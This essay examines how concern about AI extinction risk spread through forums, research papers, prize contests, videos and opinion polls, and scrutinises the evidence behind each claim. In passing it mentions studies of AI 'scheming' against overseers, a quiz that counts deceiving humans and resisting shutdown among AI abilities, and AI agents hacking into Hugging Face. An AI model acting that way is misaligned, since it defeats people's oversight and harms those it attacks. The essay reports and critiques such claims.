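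Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of the AI forums he hosted, went round the room asking people for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI ends in disaster. This is good evidence that the term had reached the US Senate, but it doesn't show who Schumer learned it from or that anyone's answer changed a bill.

Later writers have sometimes claimed more than the study by Ahmed and colleagues shows. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it for the claim that an epistemic culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. The study finds members of the community in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they have a chance to influence decisions. Showing that they did influence decisions would require other evidence, such as drafts of a bill from before and after a meeting, or a comparison with a similar office that employed nobody from the community.

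### Papers without the apocalypse

Research papers give newcomers work that a computer science department or a company will pay for. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that three subjects made up 72% of them. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had 761 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its faults, had 422, and training methods for alignment had 398. The catastrophic risks that the field cites when making its case to the public were almost absent from these papers.

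So a student can publish in the field for years without having to defend a claim about extinction or convince reviewers of one. This probably helps the community spread into universities, but it also means that conference reviewers rarely assess the argument that motivates much of the work. The count covers published papers, 97.1% of which appeared at machine learning and language processing venues, so it leaves out the forum posts in which people do defend claims about extinction.

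Only about 1% of the same papers studied people, and 0.8% drew on systems in use. Automated measurements appeared in 93.8% of them, compared with 68.5% of papers in AI ethics.

Companies also filter what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Another former OpenAI researcher described "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts are about OpenAI only.

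### Twenty-five words or fewer

The community wrote most openly for outsiders in prize competitions. *$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition*, a 2022 forum post, invited short arguments that AI risk is real and important. Entrants wrote for policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers, in either a paragraph or a "one-liner" of at most 25 words. The organisers judged entries on effectiveness and soundness and ruled out misleading ones. Entrants could borrow arguments if they cited the source. Winners gave up their copyright because the organisers planned to test the arguments on each audience and then use them for outreach.

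The entries show people tailoring arguments to their readers. One commenter wrote that corporations are already superhuman intelligences, that they do what shareholders ask with bad results, and that AI would be like that "but a thousand times faster". Directly below, the same commenter posted the same argument with governments in place of corporations and voters in place of shareholders. The first version suits readers who distrust business, and the second suits those who distrust the state.

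Another entrant argued that humans rule the earth because they are smart, so anything smarter had better be "on our side". The writer had probably borrowed the structure but could no longer remember the source, which is how a phrase comes into general use. The writer also worried that "our side" might suggest one group of people against another. Nobody had ever misunderstood it, but the writer had not talked to politicians.

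Other entries relied on the speaker as well as the words. *$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition* received entries that quoted Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's line about never trusting a computer you can't throw out of a window, and Bostrom's remark that scholars have written more about dung flies than about existential risks.

The forum's own readers were the first to object. One commenter complained that the organisers were paying for arguments "explicitly optimized to be convincing (rather than true)", paying for only one side, and asking for slogans. Somebody suggested testing whether readers could afterwards state the safety position accurately, which would reward explanation over persuasion. Others wanted half the money to go to counterarguments, or some of it to go to refutations of entrants' arguments. The organisers answered that they wanted sound arguments that were also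 effective, and that they were preparing outreach, not a debate among members. LessWrong's moderators left the post on the site but removed it from the front page, where posts are supposed to explain rather than persuade.

In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* announced the results of a $20,000 contest for arguments about AI safety. The contest drew more than 800 entries. Volunteers, 29 in all, helped to sift them, and the centre's staff checked the facts and published roughly the top tenth. If about 80 entries shared the prize money, the average prize was around $250. The centre asked anyone who planned to use the arguments in public to get in touch first, because outreach can backfire. It then offered another $20,000 for longer explanations aimed at people who had never read LessWrong or the EA Forum, hoping to widen the range of views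 that the public takes seriously.

The results post describes the volunteers' selection and the fact-checking, but mentions no test of the one-liners on lawmakers, executives or sceptical researchers. The published collection therefore records what people close to the community expected would persuade others. It is excellent evidence of their intentions and of how much thought they gave to their audience, but it cannot show that the one-liners worked.

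### Reading a forum as an anthropologist

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko proposed that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it was possible and failed to help build it. Foreseeing the punishment would give them a reason to help now. By this logic, reading the post put the reader in danger, so people called the idea Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills anyone who meets its gaze. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for years, which helped make it famous.

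The anthropologist Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, asks what kind of story the argument is and what people do with it, rather than whether it is valid, as a philosopher would. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) treat LessWrong and the basilisk as implicitly religious, meaning that people who profess no religion can still tell stories with a religious form. Their article is mainly about two long conversations with a chatbot about consciousness and the end of the world. They trace the chatbot's images to sacred texts, new religious movements, science fiction, the papers of small intellectual movements and the posts of little-known online communities. They call their perspective "ontologically neutral", meaning that they describe where a belief comes from without judging whether its object exists.

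The basilisk is easy to read in religious terms because it has an all-knowing judge, a punishment, and a special guilt for those who heard the message and did nothing. It also resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite penalty should change how a person lives. These parallels help explain why people remembered the story and why outsiders found it so strange. One notorious thread is a poor sample of a forum, however, so it remains unclear how many LessWrong readers were frightened and how many thought the story silly. A claim's resemblance to religion is also not evidence that the claim is false.

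Outsiders other than anthropologists also compared the community to a religion. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics long regarded the existential-risk community with the suspicion they would feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". That impression makes people trust a messenger less before they have examined the argument.

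### Insularity and speed

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, cites four norms that the sociologist Robert Merton attributed to good science. Scientists should share their findings, judge claims by their method, not by who makes them, set aside their own interests, and make sure somebody always checks claims. The complaint about insularity is mainly that the AI safety community breaks the second and fourth norms. According to Navaie, Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that depends on shared jargon, trust and reputation.

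Transformer reports that to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, authors must first win "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Hiring can also favor people who are already known. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently picked a team, said it was much easier to take people he already knew, because he had to vet strangers. David Krueger, a professor of AI, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

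This harms the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Another group, whose work Transformer describes, compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly works against its overseers, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. In both fields, a small circle of committed researchers could read too much into suggestive behaviour. These critics asked for more rigour because they took the risk seriously.

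It also reduces credibility, and some members seem to know this. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism, or to play it down. Those users evidently expected the link to make the message less credible. Ahmed did not say how many such posts there were, so they may be rare, but such concealment can destroy trust if an audience discovers it later.

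The community's defenders can argue that it had few other places to publish. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". As late as 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* noted that the field had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. So many overworked peer reviewers in computer science use ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, expanded its ethics statement to condemn the practice. A forum post can draw detailed public criticism within hours, for free.

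Some of that criticism is severe. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, used the EA Forum to accuse the field of holding an assumption "that approaches dogma", namely that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. Animals descend from ancestors that had to survive to reproduce, but AI systems have no such history, so he thinks researchers have mistaken possibilities for inevitabilities. The complaint about the arguments competition appeared directly under its announcement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study, asked people in the field what big mistakes their community had made. It told them to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others, presumably because the interviewers considered deference a real danger.

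This defence is strongest for the years when universities ignored the subject. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Researchers who stay on the forums today do so largely by choice. Open comment threads also don't replace outside review, because taking part requires knowing much of the community's vocabulary and having some patience with its premises, as Drexler did. The problem extends to politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base to achieve its goals.

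Like the forum writers, some of the community's critics had reasons to create a protected place for their work. Metcalf and his co-editor, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the papers in their *First Monday* issue had been hard to get published. Earlier reviewers had called some of them too negative or too sweeping, so the editors designed a "supportive" process in which the contributors reviewed one another. Other contributors to a critical collection therefore reviewed Ahmed and colleagues' account of an inward-looking community, so that account also needs an independent check.

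### A code for safety claims

Navaie's remedy for weak checking is a written code, ECAISA, with eight principles. Ordinary AI researchers show what a system can do and how well it does on average, while safety researchers have to show what it cannot be made to do and care most about the worst case. Even if a system scores 99.9%, a safety researcher needs to know about the other 0.1%. The more serious the potential harm, the stronger the evidence should be, so the code calls for measures including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. It sets four levels of disclosure, because publishing everything could reveal dangerous methods or commercial secrets.

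Navaie coded ten alignment papers as a pilot to find out whether the problem is real. Nine of the papers discussed their remaining risks or limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim.

Zero out of ten sounds damning, but the sample is tiny. Navaie used the Wilson interval, a standard way of putting limits on a proportion. When a researcher finds no cases among *n* papers, its upper limit is

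*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *n* = 10 this gives 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%. On the usual assumption of random sampling, up to about a quarter of alignment papers could have independent verification and the pilot could still have found none. Navaie did all the coding alone, and the pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show that alignment papers do worse than other AI papers. A larger study, with at least thirty papers and a second coder, is under way.

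In a separate trial of the scoring scheme on eight papers, raters agreed with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which suggests that people can apply the scheme consistently. The trial does not show that papers that score well are more often right, and Navaie claims only that the code would make safety claims easier to inspect and contest. Getting the code adopted may be harder than designing it. If only one laboratory followed the code, it would have to document its failures while its rivals kept quiet about theirs. Navaie therefore treats adoption as a coordination problem and wrote the scoring scheme for conferences and funders as well as laboratories.

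## What networks and audience figures show about the spread

Fieldwork describes newcomers who find a reading group, a forum and then a job. It can't show how many people take that route, or whether somebody who watches a video alone could end up just as worried. Researchers who study how ideas spread use two basic models. Both treat a belief as something people catch from their contacts, but they differ on how many contacts it takes.

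### One convinced friend or two

In simple contagion one contact can be enough, as with measles. Suppose that each of a person's concerned contacts independently has a 0.1 chance of persuading them. Three contacts all fail with probability 0.9³, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%

In complex contagion people need reinforcement. If someone changes their mind only after two contacts have each made a convincing case, a single distant contact achieves nothing, however eloquent. With three contacts, the chance that at least two succeed is

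3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or about 3%

| Concerned contacts | Chance if one is enough | Chance if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |

Going from three contacts who hold a belief to ten multiplies the chance of adopting it by about 2.4 under simple contagion and by more than nine under complex contagion. If people need reinforcement, as in complex contagion, a belief spreads very well in a tight forum because newcomers hear the same worry from many members. If one contact is enough, as in simple contagion, much of the contact within the forum is redundant, and a link to a stranger elsewhere does more to spread the belief.

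The models also make different predictions about broadcast media. If a video persuades one viewer in a thousand by itself, a million viewers produce a thousand converts. If people need a second source, a viewer with no concerned friends stays unpersuaded, and the video persuades people only where several members of a group watch and discuss it.

Both models predict a forum full of people who agree with each other, but the same pattern would appear if the forum changed nobody's mind and only attracted people who were already worried. A snapshot of who knows whom can't distinguish these three explanations. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because three LessWrong members who have read the same essay will probably make the same argument, and someone who found it weak the first time may well find it weak the third time.

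### Who works with whom

The most detailed network maps cover researchers rather than forum users. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. They began with 102,329 conference papers and kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords and passed a check by a language model. They then linked coauthors and dropped anyone with only one paper, which cut the network from 20,690 authors to 4,564.

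Two groups of similar size that mixed at random would have about half of their collaborations within their own group, so 83.1% is far above chance. It is less clear which researchers this figure covers. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) produce exactly the same total if the calculation uses only those two categories. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the researchers who work on both subjects, about half of the network, or assigned each of them to one side.

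Their measure of distance suggests a more modest separation between safety and ethics researchers. Five co-authorship steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs. Randomly shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors raises the figure to 21.5%.

The paper also argues that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the share was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. Almost any network with a few very prolific authors would produce a similar figure, whatever its members thought about extinction. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cuts the top 1%'s share of those paths from 58.0% to zero, but it does the same in the shuffled networks.

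If concern about superintelligence spreads by complex contagion, the separation between safety and ethics researchers matters, since few ethics researchers have two safety researchers among their co-authors. But many ethics researchers know the argument well and reject it, and more contact might not change that. Co-authorship data can't show whether someone has never met an idea or has considered it and disagrees. Citations would be a better record of who reads whom, although people also cite work to attack it. Roytburg and Miller decided not to use citations because they considered them too noisy a sign of how researchers receive each other's ideas.

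Another way to look for ideas crossing between AI ethics and AI safety is to compare the two fields' vocabulary. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers, from that field's two main conferences, with those of 1,780 safety papers. Of the safety papers, 1,397 were collected from laboratories, institutes and individual researchers, so the comparison includes work that never went through a conference. Terms such as "injustice" and "facial recognition" were characteristic of the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks appeared mostly in the safety papers. Both fields wrote about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

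The abstracts of safety and ethics papers have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the language of ethics. If ethics researchers were coming to accept the extinction warning, one would expect their papers to move towards the language of safety instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools could be making scientific prose more uniform, so the trend may not reflect any change in ideas.

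They left out blog posts, which usually lack the metadata they needed, so their map misses the forums just as Roytburg and Miller's does.

### How members say they arrived

Community surveys cover the forums and ask people directly how they found them. In the LessWrong community's 2024 survey, 260 people answered that question. The largest group, 21.9%, came through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, 17.3% through Scott Alexander's blog (Slate Star Codex, later Astral Codex Ten), and 12.7% through a friend. Even among the 42 who had arrived within the past year, eight came through the fan fiction, which Yudkowsky had finished almost a decade earlier. The story is about a boy who reasons carefully, and it evidently drew in people who weren't looking for a warning about AI.

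The survey can't measure the size of the community. It had 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024, and the organiser attributed part of the 2024 drop to promoting the survey less.

In the effective altruism movement's own 2024 survey, 17.9% of respondents had been introduced to the movement by personal contacts and 15.8% by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity. LessWrong's share fell from 39.1% in the 2014 survey to below 10% in 2024, although the number of people arriving from LessWrong could have held steady while other routes grew.

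Respondents who said what had helped them get involved typically chose three factors, and 60.9% of highly engaged members named personal contact with other effective altruists, compared with 26.5% of less engaged ones. This pattern fits complex contagion, but the causation could easily run the other way, since people who become deeply involved go to more meetings and make more friends there.

Self-selection is a serious problem in both surveys. People who follow 80,000 Hours are more likely to see its invitation to take part, and more likely to credit it in their answers. When the analysts removed respondents who had reached the effective altruism survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%.

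A larger problem is that the surveys reach only people who stayed. If a podcast reaches 100,000 listeners and 20 of them join, while members talk to 500 friends and 20 of those join, the podcast and the friends would each get the same share of the survey, even though a conversation would be 200 times as likely to recruit someone. To know which route is more persuasive, researchers would also have to count the people who heard the message and did not join.

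These questions also don't cover how someone first encountered the idea of extinction through AI. A person can join LessWrong for the essays on reasoning and ignore the posts on AI, and many effective altruists arrived through the philosopher Peter Singer's books on giving. The forum post *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* came closer, examining people's experience and their exposure to arguments about AI to help recruit safety researchers. A commenter there described a survey that had asked 70 people, in effect, "what converted you", and offered to share the results privately. Answers from 70 volunteers could suggest which arguments to test, but not how common any route is.

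### A scenario, a book and two videos

In 2025 the warning reached far larger audiences. "AI 2027", by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and may end up beyond human control. In May, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. The scenario had therefore reached the top of the US government within weeks of publication, though this doesn't mean that Vance accepted its conclusions. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of policy that favours acceleration over reducing risk.

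Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. The list reflects sales, and some buyers surely already agreed with the book's argument. Trippenbach and colleagues think the title may put others off, because people defend themselves against reminders of death. They infer this from general psychology, not from readers' reactions to the book.

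The records for videos are much better. 80,000 Hours expected its film about "AI 2027" to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours watched, or about nine and a half minutes per view. The average viewer saw 29% of the film. It cost about $160,000, including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched.

The story probably mattered more than who told it, since very different messengers succeeded with it. 80,000 Hours, a career charity with a new channel, points out that the BBC World Service also had an unusual success with a film about "AI 2027", and that an independent YouTuber's video on it did 8.1 times as well as her average. But these successes are hand-picked, and nobody has counted the videos on "AI 2027" that flopped.

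80,000 Hours saw no clear jump in views of its second film after Hank Green, a popular YouTuber, endorsed it, though it guesses that he brought in subscribers. Green had urged his followers to watch the film twice so that YouTube would recommend it to everyone. The film, about the chatbot Grok, which had called itself "MechaHitler", reached 2.7 million views, less than a third of the first film's total. This is only one case, with no comparison group, and Green's followers may have taken the film more seriously than other viewers did.

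### From watching to writing a letter

Exposure means a message reached someone, agreement means they came to accept it, and action means they did something about it. A view shows only exposure, and a view count doesn't show how many people were exposed, since one person can watch twice and another can leave after a minute.

Likes are weak evidence that the "AI 2027" film persuaded viewers or that they agreed with it. Of those who rated the film, 97.3% liked it, but only about 4% of views produced a like. Some commenters praised the lighting, while others called the film alarmist or too speculative. Even those who sincerely liked it may have been worried before they watched.

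80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches or whether they behave differently afterwards. It guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. By that estimate, 1.4 million hours of watching equal between about 4,700 and 467,000 hours of reading, so knowing the precise view count helps very little in judging the film's effect. 80,000 Hours announced the film to 500,000 newsletter subscribers. It could easily have narrowed the range by telling a randomly chosen half first and surveying both halves a few weeks later.

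Views can be a poor predictor of action, as two videos that asked viewers to write to their representatives show. In May 2025, the channel Siliconversations released a video almost entirely about that request, which drew at most 80,000 views but led to more than 2,000 emails. A film by the larger channel Rational Animations, made with the campaign group ControlAI, had 1.4 million views and reportedly led to far fewer emails. The difference between the videos' requests is the likelier explanation, though the Siliconversations audience may have been keener to begin with.

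Email counts also overstate the number of people acting. ControlAI (2026), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, counts more than 160,000 messages sent to US and UK lawmakers through its tools by more than 30,000 people. That is about five messages each, so 2,000 emails might come from only 400 people. During the same period, from December 2024 to January 2026, ControlAI worked on 14 videos with creators who had over 20 million subscribers combined. Comparing the number of senders with the number of subscribers doesn't give a meaningful conversion rate, because the creators' subscribers overlap, many never saw the videos, and some senders came by other routes.

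Search data record a small step that people take unprompted. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and into 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine. The researchers conclude that extinction warnings haven't mobilised the public and that campaigners should talk about more immediate harms, such as those to children and jobs. They are campaigners who also worry about extinction, so they had no obvious wish to find that the warnings fail.

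The timing of the August rise is striking, but the low line for "AI extinction" is harder to interpret. Charts of search trends usually show interest relative to the highest peak, so a spike caused by one dramatic story can make all earlier interest look small. Someone alarmed by Kokotajlo's scenario would also be more likely to search for "AI 2027", and someone who has just watched a half-hour film may not search at all. The "AI 2027" film drew millions of viewers in the same year that few people searched for "AI extinction". One possible explanation is that people will watch a good story about the end of the world when YouTube offers it but seldom look for more. The data also end before OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which could well have changed what people search for.

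## What surveys show about public concern and trust

View counts and search data leave out people who neither viewed material about AI risk nor searched for it. Polls reach some of those people, but pollsters have to raise the subject themselves, so the results depend heavily on what they ask. Reports of public fear often confuse agreement, worry and salience. Agreement is whether people think AI could cause extinction, worry is how much the prospect troubles them, and salience is how high the issue ranks among the problems they think important. For example, a voter can think extinction fairly likely but not worry about it, and choose a candidate based on petrol prices.

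### Agreement, worry and rank

In an October 2025 survey for Yahoo News, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% answered somewhat or very likely, and 63% thought it likely that AI would advance beyond human control. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

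In September 2026, after a series of warnings from people in the industry, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a later poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. This may not be a rise in concern, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call that a moderate risk and also say extinction is unlikely.

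Survey answers probably also depend on whether the question sets a deadline. In early 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, in a question with no time limit. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, polled 2,444 US adults using questions with deadlines. It estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The two polls also offered different answer options, so the deadlines may not explain the whole gap. When Rethink Priorities later asked people for a probability, the median was 15%, and 13% answered zero.

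The best recent figure on public worry comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults that the university ran itself in March. When asked "How concerned are you about AI", 38% said very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. The question does not mention extinction. In the same poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, with most opponents giving electricity costs as one reason. Much of the concern reported by the 80% may therefore be about wages and bills.

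Even when a survey question mentions extinction, the answers can mix how worried people are with how likely they think it is. In early 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 55% said very or somewhat worried. A forum commenter later cited that figure as the share who consider AI an existential threat, but people can worry about an outcome because it would be terrible, even if they think it very unlikely.

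Rethink Priorities avoided this by asking separately how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. These answers are more than three years old, and people may well worry more now. Still, recent polls suggest that many people expect AI to harm other people rather than themselves. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Nearly half (48.6%) rated the risk to society at one of the top two levels, but only 24.1% rated the risk to themselves that high. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, compared with the 70% who expected jobs to disappear in general.

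There is much less evidence on how people rank AI risk against other concerns. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting answers. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a narrower question about which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last of the five named dangers with 4%, behind even an asteroid impact.

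In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favours stronger regulation, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue (*AI Toplines*, 2026). This is a prediction, and an issue can become more important while still ranking far below voters' top concerns.

### When the question does the work

In the same AIPI survey, 84% of voters agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed". Campaigners like to quote results of this kind. But the question combines a claim about risk with a demand on Congress, so a voter who is unsure about the claim but thinks Congress should look into serious risks can't answer the two parts separately. Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to attract agreement, because agreeing takes less effort than finding fault.

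Other questions in the survey asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones and an alternative. Support for the ban depended heavily on the alternative. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could therefore truthfully report either 63% or 21% support for the ban from the same voters.

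The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on superintelligence risk, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Before asking about superhuman AI, the pollsters told respondents that many AI researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. After that introduction, which may have influenced their answers, 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

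Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% thought extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Part of this gap comes from the quiz itself, which treated deceiving humans and acting to prevent shutdown as things AI can already do. Safety researchers have done much to publicise these claims, so people who had absorbed their warnings would score higher. The gap therefore does not establish that learning more about AI makes people more concerned.

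### Why some people reject the 2023 statement

Hundreds of researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, which had found that AI ranked low among the causes of extinction, asked Americans about the statement in another survey, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed.

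It then looked into the disagreement by recruiting 1,101 Americans through Prolific, an online panel, and sorting the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed. An answer could contain several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will control it | 9% |
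| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection is that other problems should rank above AI. The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war encourages this objection, and some people who rejected the comparison might still support action on AI. Younger respondents raised other priorities more often than older ones (43% versus 28%), and many of them were thinking of climate change. Hardly anyone dismissed the risk as science fiction, although people who warn about AI often try to rebut that charge.

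The 23% in the second row is a share of the people who disagreed with the statement, though one reader took it to be the share of the whole public that doubts AI could cause extinction. About a quarter of the public disagreed, so the 23% amounts to roughly 6% of everyone. The true share of doubters is higher than 6%, because people can support the statement as a precaution while thinking extinction very unlikely. In a separate poll, around 30% of the public put the chance of extinction below 5%.

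None of the reasons in the table concerns the people who signed. Another reader suspected that messengers were a major factor, since people may ask whether anyone like them is concerned, and the spokesmen for AI risk have mostly been "nerdy white men". The study's author replied that this seemed to conflict with the evidence. If male messengers put women off, women should be less concerned than men, but in his organisation's surveys women were more likely to support a pause and regulation and to expect harm.

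The reply weakens the conjecture without refuting it. Women might be more cautious about new technology for other reasons, and a more varied set of messengers might have made them more concerned still. The comparison covers only sex, not race, class or politics. The absence of complaints about messengers is weak evidence because, as the author warns, people may not know why they hold an opinion and may invent a respectable reason afterwards. The experiment he suggested, which varies the messenger, would be a much better test.

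### Whom people trust

Americans trust AI scientists less than they trust other scientists, according to a *PNAS Nexus* study described in ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed thousands of Americans for the study between 2023 and 2025. Respondents used five-point scales, with higher scores being more favourable.

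| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56–3.60 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the public's values | 2.67 | 3.19–3.22 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.26–2.33 | 2.85–2.93 | 2.99 |

AI scientists' trust score of 2.97 is close to the middle of the scale, so the public is lukewarm about them, not hostile. They score lowest on unintended consequences, and that score barely changed between 2024 and 2025. The term "AI scientists" covers both the people who build the systems and the people who warn about them. A respondent who thinks AI research has dangerous side effects already agrees with much of what a scientist such as Hinton says, so the low score could hurt a researcher who promises that AI is safe more than one who warns that it isn't.

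AI scientists are also less likely than climate scientists, for now, to lose part of their audience over politics. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in views of climate science, but only 2% to 7% for AI.

When Bryson Gillette asked people whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, the most common answers included AI researchers at universities, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody, as did 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. People who scored low on the quiz trusted company executives and engineers as much as university and non-profit researchers.

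The public is more skeptical of the companies. In Seismic's survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests at heart, while 33% disagreed. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, only 24% of likely voters wanted companies to write their own safety standards and check whether they were meeting them, while 62% wanted the government to do it. Democrats (67%), Republicans (61%) and independents (57%) all preferred the government. The AIPI question measures support for oversight more directly than personal trust, because a voter can believe that an executive is honest and still not want him to check his own company's safety.

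Democrats and Republicans differ more about AI in some polls than in others. Eom and colleagues found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans saw a high risk for society, though the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Five months later, 49% of Democrats but 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac University that they were very concerned about AI. Politics may have changed in between, or the parties may agree about the danger but differ in how much it worries them. A pollster who asked only one of the two questions would miss that difference.

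### How far AI researchers agree

People who cannot check the argument may ask what experts think. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people replied, of whom 1,580 remained after those invited by mistake were removed.

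Researchers estimated the probability that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and drastic disempowerment of humanity. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. It would be inaccurate to say that AI researchers as a group either expect extinction or dismiss it. Because the question also covers disempowerment, a researcher who answered 10% may think extinction itself is much less likely.

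Many researchers are optimistic about advanced AI but still see a serious danger. In the 2023 round, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views, and either side could quote them.

The answers change dramatically with the choice of people, as surveys with similar questions show.

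| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Leaders and thinkers in the existential-risk community, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience before a public event on the subject at Harvard | 50% | 50.5% |

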